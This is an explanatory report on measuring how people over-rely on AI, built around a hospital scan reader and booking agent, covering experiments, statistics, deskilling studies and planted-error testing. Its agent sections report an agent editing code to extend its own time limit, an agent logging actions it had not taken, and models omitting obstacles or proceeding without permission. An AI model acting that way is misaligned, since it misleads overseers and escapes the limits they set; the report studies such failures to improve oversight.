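The largest of the recent experiments tested members of the public on reasoning puzzles. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school, reports the experiment and uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that took some thought. Some could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the questions and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, on the rest.

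In the first study, with 359 people, those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access raised their confidence by nearly 12 points, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

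The 79.8% covers only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot. They consulted it on 52.8% of the faulty trials, so they followed about 42% of all its wrong answers. The 79.8% is more relevant to a radiologist whose screen always shows the AI's reading, and the 42% to a doctor who can choose whether to open a chatbot. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to come up with themselves. Participants got 54% of the questions wrong without it, so many who followed a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

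People with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time still did slightly better overall than people without it, at about 51% against 46%, because its right answers helped more than its wrong answers hurt. This doesn't make the chatbot safe, because an average counts every question the same. In medicine, the 14 points lost on trials where the chatbot was wrong could include the most serious errors.

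Shaw and Nave then tested whether time pressure, or incentives combined with feedback, changed how people used the chatbot's advice. A 30-second limit made people less accurate but had no reliable effect on how well they told right advice from wrong. In the third study, some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong chatbot answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. But when the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was 45.5%, lower than the 64.2% that people with the same incentives achieved without the chatbot.

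That improvement may be hard to reproduce at work. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it's unclear which one helped, and radiologists rarely find out within seconds whether they were right. The puzzles are also unlike professional work, because they are designed to mislead and most participants had no special training in them. The study is good evidence that people can accept wrong answers they could have worked out for themselves, but it can't be used to estimate how often hospital staff would do so.

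### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the hospital's radiologists see 60 wrong readings in a test and reject every one. Their true acceptance rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of seeing no accepted errors in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

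If the hospital's radiologists accept no wrong readings in 60 trials, the upper bound on their acceptance rate is about 5%. The hospital can then say that they probably accept fewer than 1 in 20 wrong readings like those in the test, but not that they accept none. If the AI misreads 40 of every 1,000 scans, the radiologists could still accept up to 2 of those errors. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 trials with no accepted errors.

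A perfect score is often unnecessary. If the hospital can tolerate 10 errors per 1,000 scans with its first model, its radiologists can accept up to 25% of that model's errors. If they accept no more than 9 errors in 60 independent trials, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 25%. It should set this limit before the test, because people who already know that 11 errors were accepted are likely to find reasons to allow 11.

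Comparing two versions of a tool can take more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 25% to 60%, the hospital would need about 28 independent trials with each version. For a rise from 25% to 35%, it would need more than 300 with each. A small test can therefore detect a large drop in checking but will usually miss a modest one.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which fails when one person contributes several. A radiologist who rejects one wrong reading is probably a careful checker and will probably reject the next. Ten trials with that person tell the hospital a lot about one radiologist and little about the others. A standard correction is:

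equivalent independent trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Here *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results, from 0 for none to 1 if they always respond in the same way. If *r* is 0.3, a made-up but plausible value, 60 trials without an accepted error have quite different meanings:

| Radiologists | Wrong readings each | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
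|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| 20 | 3 | 37.5 | 8% |
| 6 | 10 | 16.2 | 17% |

If nobody accepts an error, the test gives no information about *r*, so the hospital has to use a value from another study or assume a cautious one. The simplest protection is to recruit more people and give each of them fewer wrong readings.

The published experiments account in different ways for the fact that answers from the same person are related. The breast-imaging study treated each of its 20 residents as a cluster of answers, and cautions that results from so small a sample may not generalise. Shaw and Nave used models that allow for differences between both people and questions. Chanda and colleagues calculated uncertainty by resampling physicians rather than individual answers. This barely mattered for the 48 cases where a physician was right and CORA was wrong, because there was only about one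 such case per physician. The estimate of how often physicians gave up the right answer in these cases was still imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 49%.

Planted errors can also be too similar. If 60 radiologists all see the same misread scan, the hospital learns only how persuasive that one mistake is. It needs to test a range of radiologists and a range of scans before it can generalise to other radiologists and other scans.

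### How often should the AI be wrong?

Researchers plant many errors because each one provides data. The AI's suggestions were wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms in the main part of Dratsch's study, and about half the time in the physician trials and the Wharton experiments. By comparison, the hospital's first model is wrong on 1 scan in 25, and its better model on 1 in 50.

People who notice several AI mistakes in an hour are likely to start checking more carefully, and some will guess that the test is about catching errors. At work, the same people may go for days without seeing a mistake and grow complacent. A test with frequent errors will therefore tend to underestimate how often people accept the AI's mistakes at work, and the more accurate the real tool is, the larger the underestimate may be.

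Frequent errors make people rely less on an AI only if they notice the errors. In the Wharton experiments, people who got no feedback still followed most of the faulty advice they consulted, even though half of all the advice was wrong. A high error rate in a test is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a high acceptance rate.

Testing at realistic error rates takes more scans, but it is feasible. To get 60 wrong readings at the first model's 4% error rate, the hospital needs 1,500 scans. If 20 radiologists split them evenly, each would review 75 scans, including three that the model misread, in just under an hour at 45 seconds per scan. Testing the better model would take sessions of nearly two hours. Many hospitals don't have 20 radiologists to spare, so several might have to run the test together, or the tool's maker could organise it.

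Even this test can't recreate a year of working with a reliable AI. A run of correct readings at the start, as in the mammography study, builds some trust but much less than months of use. The hospital could test radiologists who have already used the tool elsewhere and compare them with newcomers, although the two groups may differ in other ways. A later section covers planting occasional errors in live work, which comes even closer to the conditions of long-term use.

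Other features of a test can push the result the other way. Participants know that no patient will suffer, so they may accept an answer they would have checked on the ward. But physical danger doesn't always make people intervene. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Some of these distortions raise acceptance and others lower it, so an analyst should be wary of correcting a test result with a simple multiplier.

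### Can simulated users replace people?

Developers could use simulated users, such as a language model told to behave like a tired radiologist, to try every version of an interface, including versions too early or too risky to show to patients or staff. The model costs far less than a real radiologist and can work through thousands of cases overnight.

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six language models diagnosed 1,273 cases from a medical exam in conversation with simulated patients. In ordinary conversations, the models' accuracy stayed within 6 points of their score on the plain exam questions. When the simulated patients had cognitive biases, all six models became markedly less accurate. Developers could use simulations like these to find weaknesses in a model before any patient talks to it.

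But the study involved no human participants, so it can't show whether real patients would express their biases in the same way. It also measured how the user affected the AI, whereas a test of overreliance needs to measure how the AI affects the user, which is harder to simulate. A simulated radiologist doesn't get tired, worry about the queue or gradually come to trust a tool unless the developer instructs it to, in which case the developer has decided the result in advance. It may also accept a wrong output because it runs on a similar model and makes the same mistake, which isn't evidence of what a person would do. Similarly, the simulated control-room crews described earlier needed a hidden agent to keep their behaviour realistic.

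Running a simulation more times doesn't show whether its results apply to people. If a simulated radiologist accepted none of 10,000 wrong readings, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would put its acceptance rate below 0.03%, but only in the simulation. To find out whether the bound also holds for people, a hospital would have to give the same wrong readings to real radiologists and compare the results error by error. The simulated and real groups could each accept 25% of the wrong readings without accepting any of the same ones. A hospital that redesigned its screen around the simulated group's mistakes would then be trying to prevent mistakes its radiologists don't make.

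Until someone has made that comparison for a similar task, simulated users are best used only for preparation. They can check that the instructions make sense and suggest which of 200 possible wrong readings look most convincing, so that the hospital can use its hour with the radiologists to test those.

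## Why are general-purpose assistants and agents harder to assess?

The hospital's scan reader does one job for one kind of user, and a biopsy can eventually show whether it was right. Suppose the hospital also gives every employee a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot built on a language model. A radiologist uses it to draft a report, a nurse asks about a drug dose, a manager has it summarise 200 complaints, and a porter asks whether to retrain as a paramedic. Methods designed for specialised tools need a defined task, a known user and a right answer, and at least one of these is usually missing when people use the assistant.

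### What the earlier methods need

| Method | What the analyst needs | Problem with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A map of the process, step by step | Staff make up the process as they go |
| STPA | A control structure showing who directs what | Anyone can be the user, and the assistant can influence almost any decision |
| HRA | A defined task and a definition of failure | "Using the assistant" covers thousands of tasks, so it has no single error probability |
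| Scenario test | Typical users and cases with known answers | No set of cases covers every use, and many requests have no single right answer |

What is missing depends on the request. The nurse's question has a right answer, and the hospital knows how its nurses work, but nobody included asking the chatbot for a dose in the list of tasks. The manager's task is clear, but two accurate summaries could stress different complaints. The porter's question has no right answer that the hospital could look up.

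The hospital can get some of the information it needs by picking a few uses and analysing each as if it were a separate tool. For example, it could sample the requests staff make, choose those where a wrong answer would do the most harm, and test nurses on dose questions with planted errors. This would still miss rare uses. If a random sample of 300 requests includes none about chemotherapy, the 3 ÷ *n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% of all requests. If staff make 5,000 requests a day, up to about 50 of them could be about chemotherapy.

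### Why the usual measures break down

Even for a single use, reliance on an assistant is hard to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues identify three reasons.

In most experiments on reliance, the AI makes one recommendation and the person accepts or rejects it, but a conversation has no single decision point. A radiologist working with an assistant might ask for possible causes of a shadow, question one of them, add another and request a shorter draft. By the fifth message, it is hard to say which ideas came from whom. The assistant's opening list may also have determined which diseases the radiologist considered, even if they rejected everything on it.

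Answers can also be partly right. A user may accept one sentence and reject the next, or agree with the general argument but doubt a particular fact. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of someone who finds the AI's argument for one option convincing but picks the other. Measures based on agreement would count this as no reliance.

The last problem is that people use assistants for purposes with different standards of success. A drug dose is right or wrong, but people can reasonably disagree about what makes career advice good, and the results of following it may take years to appear.

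### Testing the proposed measures on one false figure

For drafted text, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's draft remains in the final version. One such measure is edit distance (the number of changes between the two versions) divided by the length of the text. Suppose the assistant drafts a 400-word scan report containing 20 factual claims, one of which is false. The draft gives the width of a lump as 4 mm, but the scan shows 14 mm. One radiologist corrects only that figure. Another replaces 80 words to improve the style but leaves the figure uncorrected.

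| | Corrects the figure | Improves the style |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 1 of 400 (0.25%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| True claims kept | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| False claims kept | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The radiologist who corrected the figure looks far more reliant by edit distance than the one who signed a false report. Another proposed measure, comparing the meaning of the two texts by computer, could easily fail in the same way, because a sentence with "4 mm" is nearly identical to one with "14 mm".

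Counting acceptance claim by claim, which is also on their list, gives the right answer here, but someone has to split the draft into claims and check all 20. At two minutes each, that takes 40 minutes, perhaps longer than writing the report from scratch. The method also misses omissions. If the draft doesn't mention a second lump, there is no claim to accept or reject.

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome. People who use the AI have relied on it appropriately if they achieve the desired outcome, and overrelied if they don't. This at least lets the hospital study the porter's question, by asking a year later how things went. But outcomes also depend on luck. If the treating doctor happens to notice that the lump is 14 mm wide, the patient gets the right care, and the radiologist who signed the false figure counts as having relied on the AI appropriately. If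 the report is correct but the patient misses the follow-up appointment, the radiologist counts as having overrelied.

A more promising suggestion is to plant errors and record whether users check the assistant's output. The hospital could put the false figure into drafts and record who opens the scan to check the measurement before signing. This works because it restores the defined task, the known user and the right answer, which makes it a scenario test for one use of the assistant.

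### The Offloading Score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to measure how much of the work a person hands over to AI, whatever the task. Their method compares what the person did with an estimate of what they would have done without AI:

1. Software records the person's clicks, keystrokes and screen.
2. A language model turns the recording into a list of *n* steps.
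3. The model replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have needed without AI, which gives a longer list of *m* steps.
4. The score is the share of steps saved.

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Suppose a radiologist writes a report in 10 steps, and the assistant helps with two of them. If those two would have taken 12 steps without AI, the list of steps without AI has 8 + 12 = 20 steps, and the score is (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or 0.5.

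To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 in that group and 0.308 in the other, a significant difference (p = 0.018). Alternative measures, such as the share of the final code that came from AI and how demanding people found the work, did not differ significantly between the groups.

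The advantage over the rival measures is smaller than this suggests. The share of AI code was nearly three times as high in the one-hour group (15.2% against 5.2%), and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072). A much simpler measure, the share of steps that involved AI, differed significantly, at 16.4% against 9.7% (p = 0.03). Padmakumar and colleagues report it as a background statistic, not as a rival measure. Estimating what people would have done without AI may therefore add little to counting how often they used it, at least for telling the two groups apart.

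They also asked the developers 10 questions about how their own application worked. If handing work to AI weakens understanding, developers with higher offloading scores should remember less. The correlation between offloading score and recall was −0.145, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The best competing measure had a correlation of −0.101, and both are very weak. With 40 people, a result of −0.145 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.44 to +0.17, so the study can't show whether the relationship is negative or positive.

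The correlation strengthened to −0.440 after Padmakumar and colleagues excluded about 30% of the developers, a cluster with moderate to high scores and high recall. These developers contradicted the expected pattern, and excluding such people produces a negative correlation even where none exists. For example, if 100 developers were split into four groups of 25, one for each combination of high or low score and high or low recall, the correlation would be zero. Excluding the 25 with high scores and high recall would change it to −0.5. The −0.440 correlation is therefore no evidence that offloading harms understanding.

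Padmakumar and colleagues give a reason for treating the cluster separately. Five of its 11 members said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model. People who use AI to learn may well offload a lot of work to it and still understand the result. To test this, researchers would have to identify learners by how they use AI before looking at their recall, then check whether the pattern holds in a new group.

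The exclusion also undermines the use they propose for the score. They suggest that a high enough score could identify overreliance in people outside the cluster, even when nobody has measured their understanding. But whether someone belongs to the cluster depends partly on recall, so an analyst can't tell whether the threshold applies to a new user with a high score.

The study is more useful for its description of what people did under time pressure. Developers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their labelled interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. A hospital could treat this as a reason to test its assistant on busy shifts. It can't use the score to determine how often staff accept wrong output, because someone who hands over half the work and checks all of it can get the same score as someone who checks nothing.

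### Approving steps that someone else performed

An AI agent takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a hospital's booking system. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a person asks for and what the agent does. For example, when Sakana AI tested an agent that runs scientific experiments, some experiments exceeded the time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A person who saw only the finished result could easily have missed this.

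Many agents ask for permission before important steps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that it is often a mistake for an analyst to count each approval as a safeguard. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

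A rough calculation shows how much fatigue could matter. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a harmful mistake. The chance of at least one harmful mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. If a person reviewing each step catches half of the mistakes, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 22%. If they check this well for only the first 10 steps and then approve everything, the chance is 36%, close to the 39% with no review.

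The hospital could therefore ask for fewer approvals so that each one gets more attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, letting software check the rest, and grouping related actions for review together. A hazard analysis can help choose which actions need approval. For example, a person would need to approve deleting a patient's record but not opening a file.

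Approvals also have to come with the means to use them. Passi and Singh, who studied a computational biology laboratory, argue that effective oversight needs four things. Suppose the hospital has an agent that reads scan reports and books follow-up scans, and a clerk who approves its work. Each of the four could fail, and each failure could become a causal scenario in an STPA:

| What the clerk needs | How it could fail |
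|---|---|
| Knowledge of the agent's abilities and limits | The clerk doesn't know that the agent can't read handwritten notes |
| A view of what it is doing | The screen shows "46 bookings made" but not the reports the agent skipped |
| Control over what it does | The clerk can accept or reject all 46 bookings but can't correct one |
| Time to intervene | The appointment letters go out before the clerk has read the list |

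Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without careful checking. An STPA of the booking agent would then need an extra line in its control structure, from the clerk's approvals to the company that makes the model. The argument is plausible, but they have not measured the loop in a real product.

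They argue that people's adaptation to search engines may not carry over to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. Much of their evidence that people struggle comes from users' own accounts. A better test would compare how many planted errors new and experienced users catch.

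### Can people find an agent's mistakes?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three small studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, who came from a large technology company in at least the first two studies.

In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three then found the right answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. A participant read the log and believed it, but the cart held only two of the items.

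The second study compared three ways of summarising work the agent had finished: a flowchart of its actions, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each design came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible sequence of steps without showing that one of them went wrong.

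The checklist also had a weakness. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand and ticked off any requirement that was recorded as met in the agent's log, even when the agent hadn't met it. This is realistic, because software that summarises an agent's log would repeat the log's mistakes. Hazard analysts should therefore count a summary and its log as one source of evidence.

The third study tested an improved interface based on the checklist. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. A hospital that judged the new interface by review time and staff confidence would have called it a success. If confident staff then ask for fewer second opinions, the interface could make the hospital less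 safe.

The agent in the second study ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. A newer agent would probably find the child's ticket price, but users may check its work less, as with the better scan reader. Passi and Singh warn that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee.

### When the agent leaves out what went wrong

People who oversee agents often rely on the agent's own report of its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers one of two new models, Astra, for people's hardest projects. According to the system card, which describes the models' safety testing, both performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model acts as people intend, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

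According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI dropped plans to launch the model in October after tests found several problems. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission and did not always accurately disclose what it had and had not done.

In the hospital, an obstacle that the agent doesn't mention could lead to an omission error. Suppose the booking agent should read 12 files of scan reports but can't open one of them, and reports only that it made 46 bookings. The clerk could check all 46, find them correct, and still not discover that the patients in the unopened file have no appointments. A scenario test that planted only wrong bookings would not reveal this risk, so the hospital should also plant a file that the agent can't open.

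In STPA terms, the agent both does the work and supplies the clerk's feedback about it. The remedy is feedback that doesn't pass through the agent. For example, ordinary software could count the files in the folder and the files the agent opened, and show the clerk that the agent opened 11 of 12. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of their actions. They also suggest giving an agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports that it can't.

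OpenAI's finding is about models' reports, so it doesn't show how often a clerk would notice the gap. The result may also depend on the software and instructions around the model, so the hospital should test the complete system it plans to use.

### Emotional reliance

People also turn to assistants for comfort and company, where there may be no wrong output to accept. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a taxonomy of relational risks for studying such cases. It lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified. It lists 35 harms separately, such as loneliness or a loss of autonomy. STPA separates hazards from losses in a similar way.

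Nguyen and colleagues applied both lists to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but harm was visible in only 12 (10.5%), so at least 60 conversations contained the behaviours without visible harm. They warn that the behaviours do not prove harm, and that harm can occur without them. The most common behaviour was telling the AI about one's private life, which many people do with no ill effects.

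The harm figure has limits too. A transcript won't show that someone stopped seeing friends unless they mention it, and people whose conversations went badly may be less willing to donate them. Five conversations also contained about 61% of the messages that showed the behaviours. A company that treated any single behaviour as a danger sign would flag nearly two-thirds of these conversations. Nguyen and colleagues instead recommend stepping in when several behaviours recur and build on one another, for example when someone repeatedly seeks comfort from the AI, defers to its judgement and becomes distressed when it responds badly.

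## How can an assessment cover reliance that changes after deployment?

Suppose the hospital tests its radiologists before using the scan reader and finds that they accept 25% of the AI's wrong readings, so 10 errors get through in every 1,000 scans. A year later the model is the same, but the radiologists have got used to it and accept 60% of its wrong readings, so 24 errors get through. The figure in the safety assessment is still 10. To notice the change, the hospital has to keep measuring this acceptance rate after launch. It also has to decide beforehand which results would make it repeat the assessment.

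### Why a launch result goes out of date

People tend to check a reliable tool less as they get used to it. Stein therefore warns that how well they oversee an AI at launch may not predict how well they oversee it two years later.

The way the AI presents its help may also matter. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) summarises the psychologist Spatola's own experiments. People relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so the hospital can't use it to predict an acceptance rate. The findings are a good reason to test radiologists again after months of use, and perhaps to compare a screen that displays "clear" with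 one that only suggests where to look.

Skills can fade too. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes a study of accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade. When the system was removed, many had forgotten how to do some routine tasks. Newcomers may never learn the skill at all. In a randomised study by the AI company Anthropic, also reported by Qazinform, 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The experiment measured what people learned from one task, so it is more relevant to the hospital's trainees than to a specialist with 20 years' experience.

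Managers adjust too. A Knowledge at Wharton commentary describes how each productivity gain becomes the new baseline and deadlines tighten. It offers no data, but the same could happen in the hospital. If the AI lets radiologists finish early, managers may raise the target from 80 scans an hour to 100, which cuts the time for each scan from 45 seconds to 36.

A model update can make users' knowledge of the AI's weaknesses outdated. Suppose the old version often missed faint lesions behind the ribs, and radiologists learned to check there themselves. The new version finds those lesions but misses some next to the heart. It makes fewer errors overall, but the radiologists are still checking behind the ribs instead of next to the heart.

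### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

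| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after the AI was introduced. Detection with the AI, at 25.3%, was no better than it had been before the AI arrived, and may have been worse. An analyst who compared it only with the later unaided rate of 22.4% would miss this and conclude that the AI had improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. A hospital can avoid this problem by measuring its radiologists' unaided performance before it installs the tool.

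The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, argues that a heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

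The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate. But the study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing. Detection was lower than before even on days when the AI was on, as one would expect if a busier schedule affected everyone. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one.

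### What later studies found

Two longer studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The study measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across.

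| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would only partly reassure the hospital, because its radiologists will keep using the AI indefinitely.

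The Norwegian results also do not rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more growths, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. Doctors who largely ignored the AI would have had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

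Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half the examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the findings but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

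The evidence is too mixed to assume that radiologists will or won't lose their skills. Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. Until those trials are done, the hospital will learn more from monitoring its own staff than from the existing evidence.

### Override rates and checking times

The cheapest data come from the software's own logs, which can record how often radiologists overrule the AI. Suppose they overrule 3% of its readings, or 30 in every 1,000 scans. Whether this is good news depends on how often the AI is wrong:

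| | AI wrong on 2% | AI wrong on 4% | AI wrong on 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings per 1,000 scans | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| Readings overruled | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Most errors the radiologists can have caught | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Fewest errors that got through | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Lowest possible wrong-output acceptance rate | 0% | 25% | 75% |

A 3% override rate may be fine with the most accurate model, but with the least accurate one it means at least three-quarters of the errors were not overridden. The hospital could move from the middle column to the last without changing its AI, for example if it bought a new scanner and the model made more errors on its images. The managers would still see an override rate of 3%.

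The table shows only the best case. If all 30 overrides in the first column were of correct readings, the radiologists accepted all 20 errors. The hospital can check whether the overrides were correct by sending those scans to another radiologist, which is manageable because there are only 30. Errors that the radiologists accepted are much harder to find because they are among the other 970 scans.

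Stein treats a fall in how often users change the AI's output as a possible early sign of overreliance. The rate could also fall because an update made the model more accurate, so the hospital needs to track the AI's error rate too.

Logs can also record how long each scan stays open. A radiologist who signs after four seconds can't have examined the whole lung, so very short times are strong evidence of a skipped check. Longer times are weaker evidence of a good check, because someone can spend more time on an image while searching less of it. In the Norwegian study, doctors took longer over their inspections when the AI was on, but Pedersen and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when they had AI.

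Staff surveys are a poor substitute for these measurements. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. But people may not notice when they are losing skills. In a study reported by MIT News, people used a chatbot to help them judge the news, and roughly a quarter felt they were improving even as their performance declined. According to MIT Media Lab, the chatbot had raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it, which may have made the decline harder to notice.

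### Planting errors in live work

Airports have long tested baggage screeners during ordinary shifts. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals that the threat was fake. Real threats are far too rare to measure how well each screener detects them, so supervisors calculate how many of the fake ones each screener catches.

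A hospital could do something similar with the scan reader:

1. Take an old scan with a confirmed diagnosis and give it an invented patient's name.
2. Attach a wrong AI reading, preferably a mistake that the model really made.
3. Put the scan in a radiologist's normal queue.
4. When the radiologist signs the report, reveal the test and stop the report from leaving the system.
5. Record whether the radiologist caught the error.

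Suppose each of the hospital's 10 radiologists gets one planted error a week. That makes 130 in three months, and at 45 seconds each they take less than two hours to read in total. To observe 130 natural errors, the hospital would have to establish the correct diagnosis for about 3,250 scans with the first model, or 6,500 with the better one.

Preparing the cases takes more time than reading them. Someone has to choose convincing scans, remove patients' details and replace cases that radiologists have started to recognise. The planted errors may still be easier or harder to spot than the model's current mistakes, so the results are better for tracking change than for calculating exactly how many tumours are missed.

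The most serious objection is that a planted error could harm someone. An airport can rescan a bag within seconds, but a false report that reached a patient's record could lead to the wrong treatment. Using invented patients limits this risk. Changing the AI's reading of a current patient's scan is more realistic, but a real tumour could go unreported if the hospital failed to remove the error. The hospital should therefore treat the planting system as a hazard in its own right and have separate software confirm that every test case has been removed.

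Planted errors can also make people more careful. Stein reports that pilots benefit most from training that exposes them to deliberate automation failures instead of only warning them about failures. The added care is a useful side effect, but it means the results apply only while the planting continues. If the hospital stopped planting errors, its radiologists might go back to checking less.

### Regular work without the AI

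Planted errors test how radiologists respond to bad advice, but the hospital has to switch the AI off to find out whether they can still read a scan unaided. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice without it.

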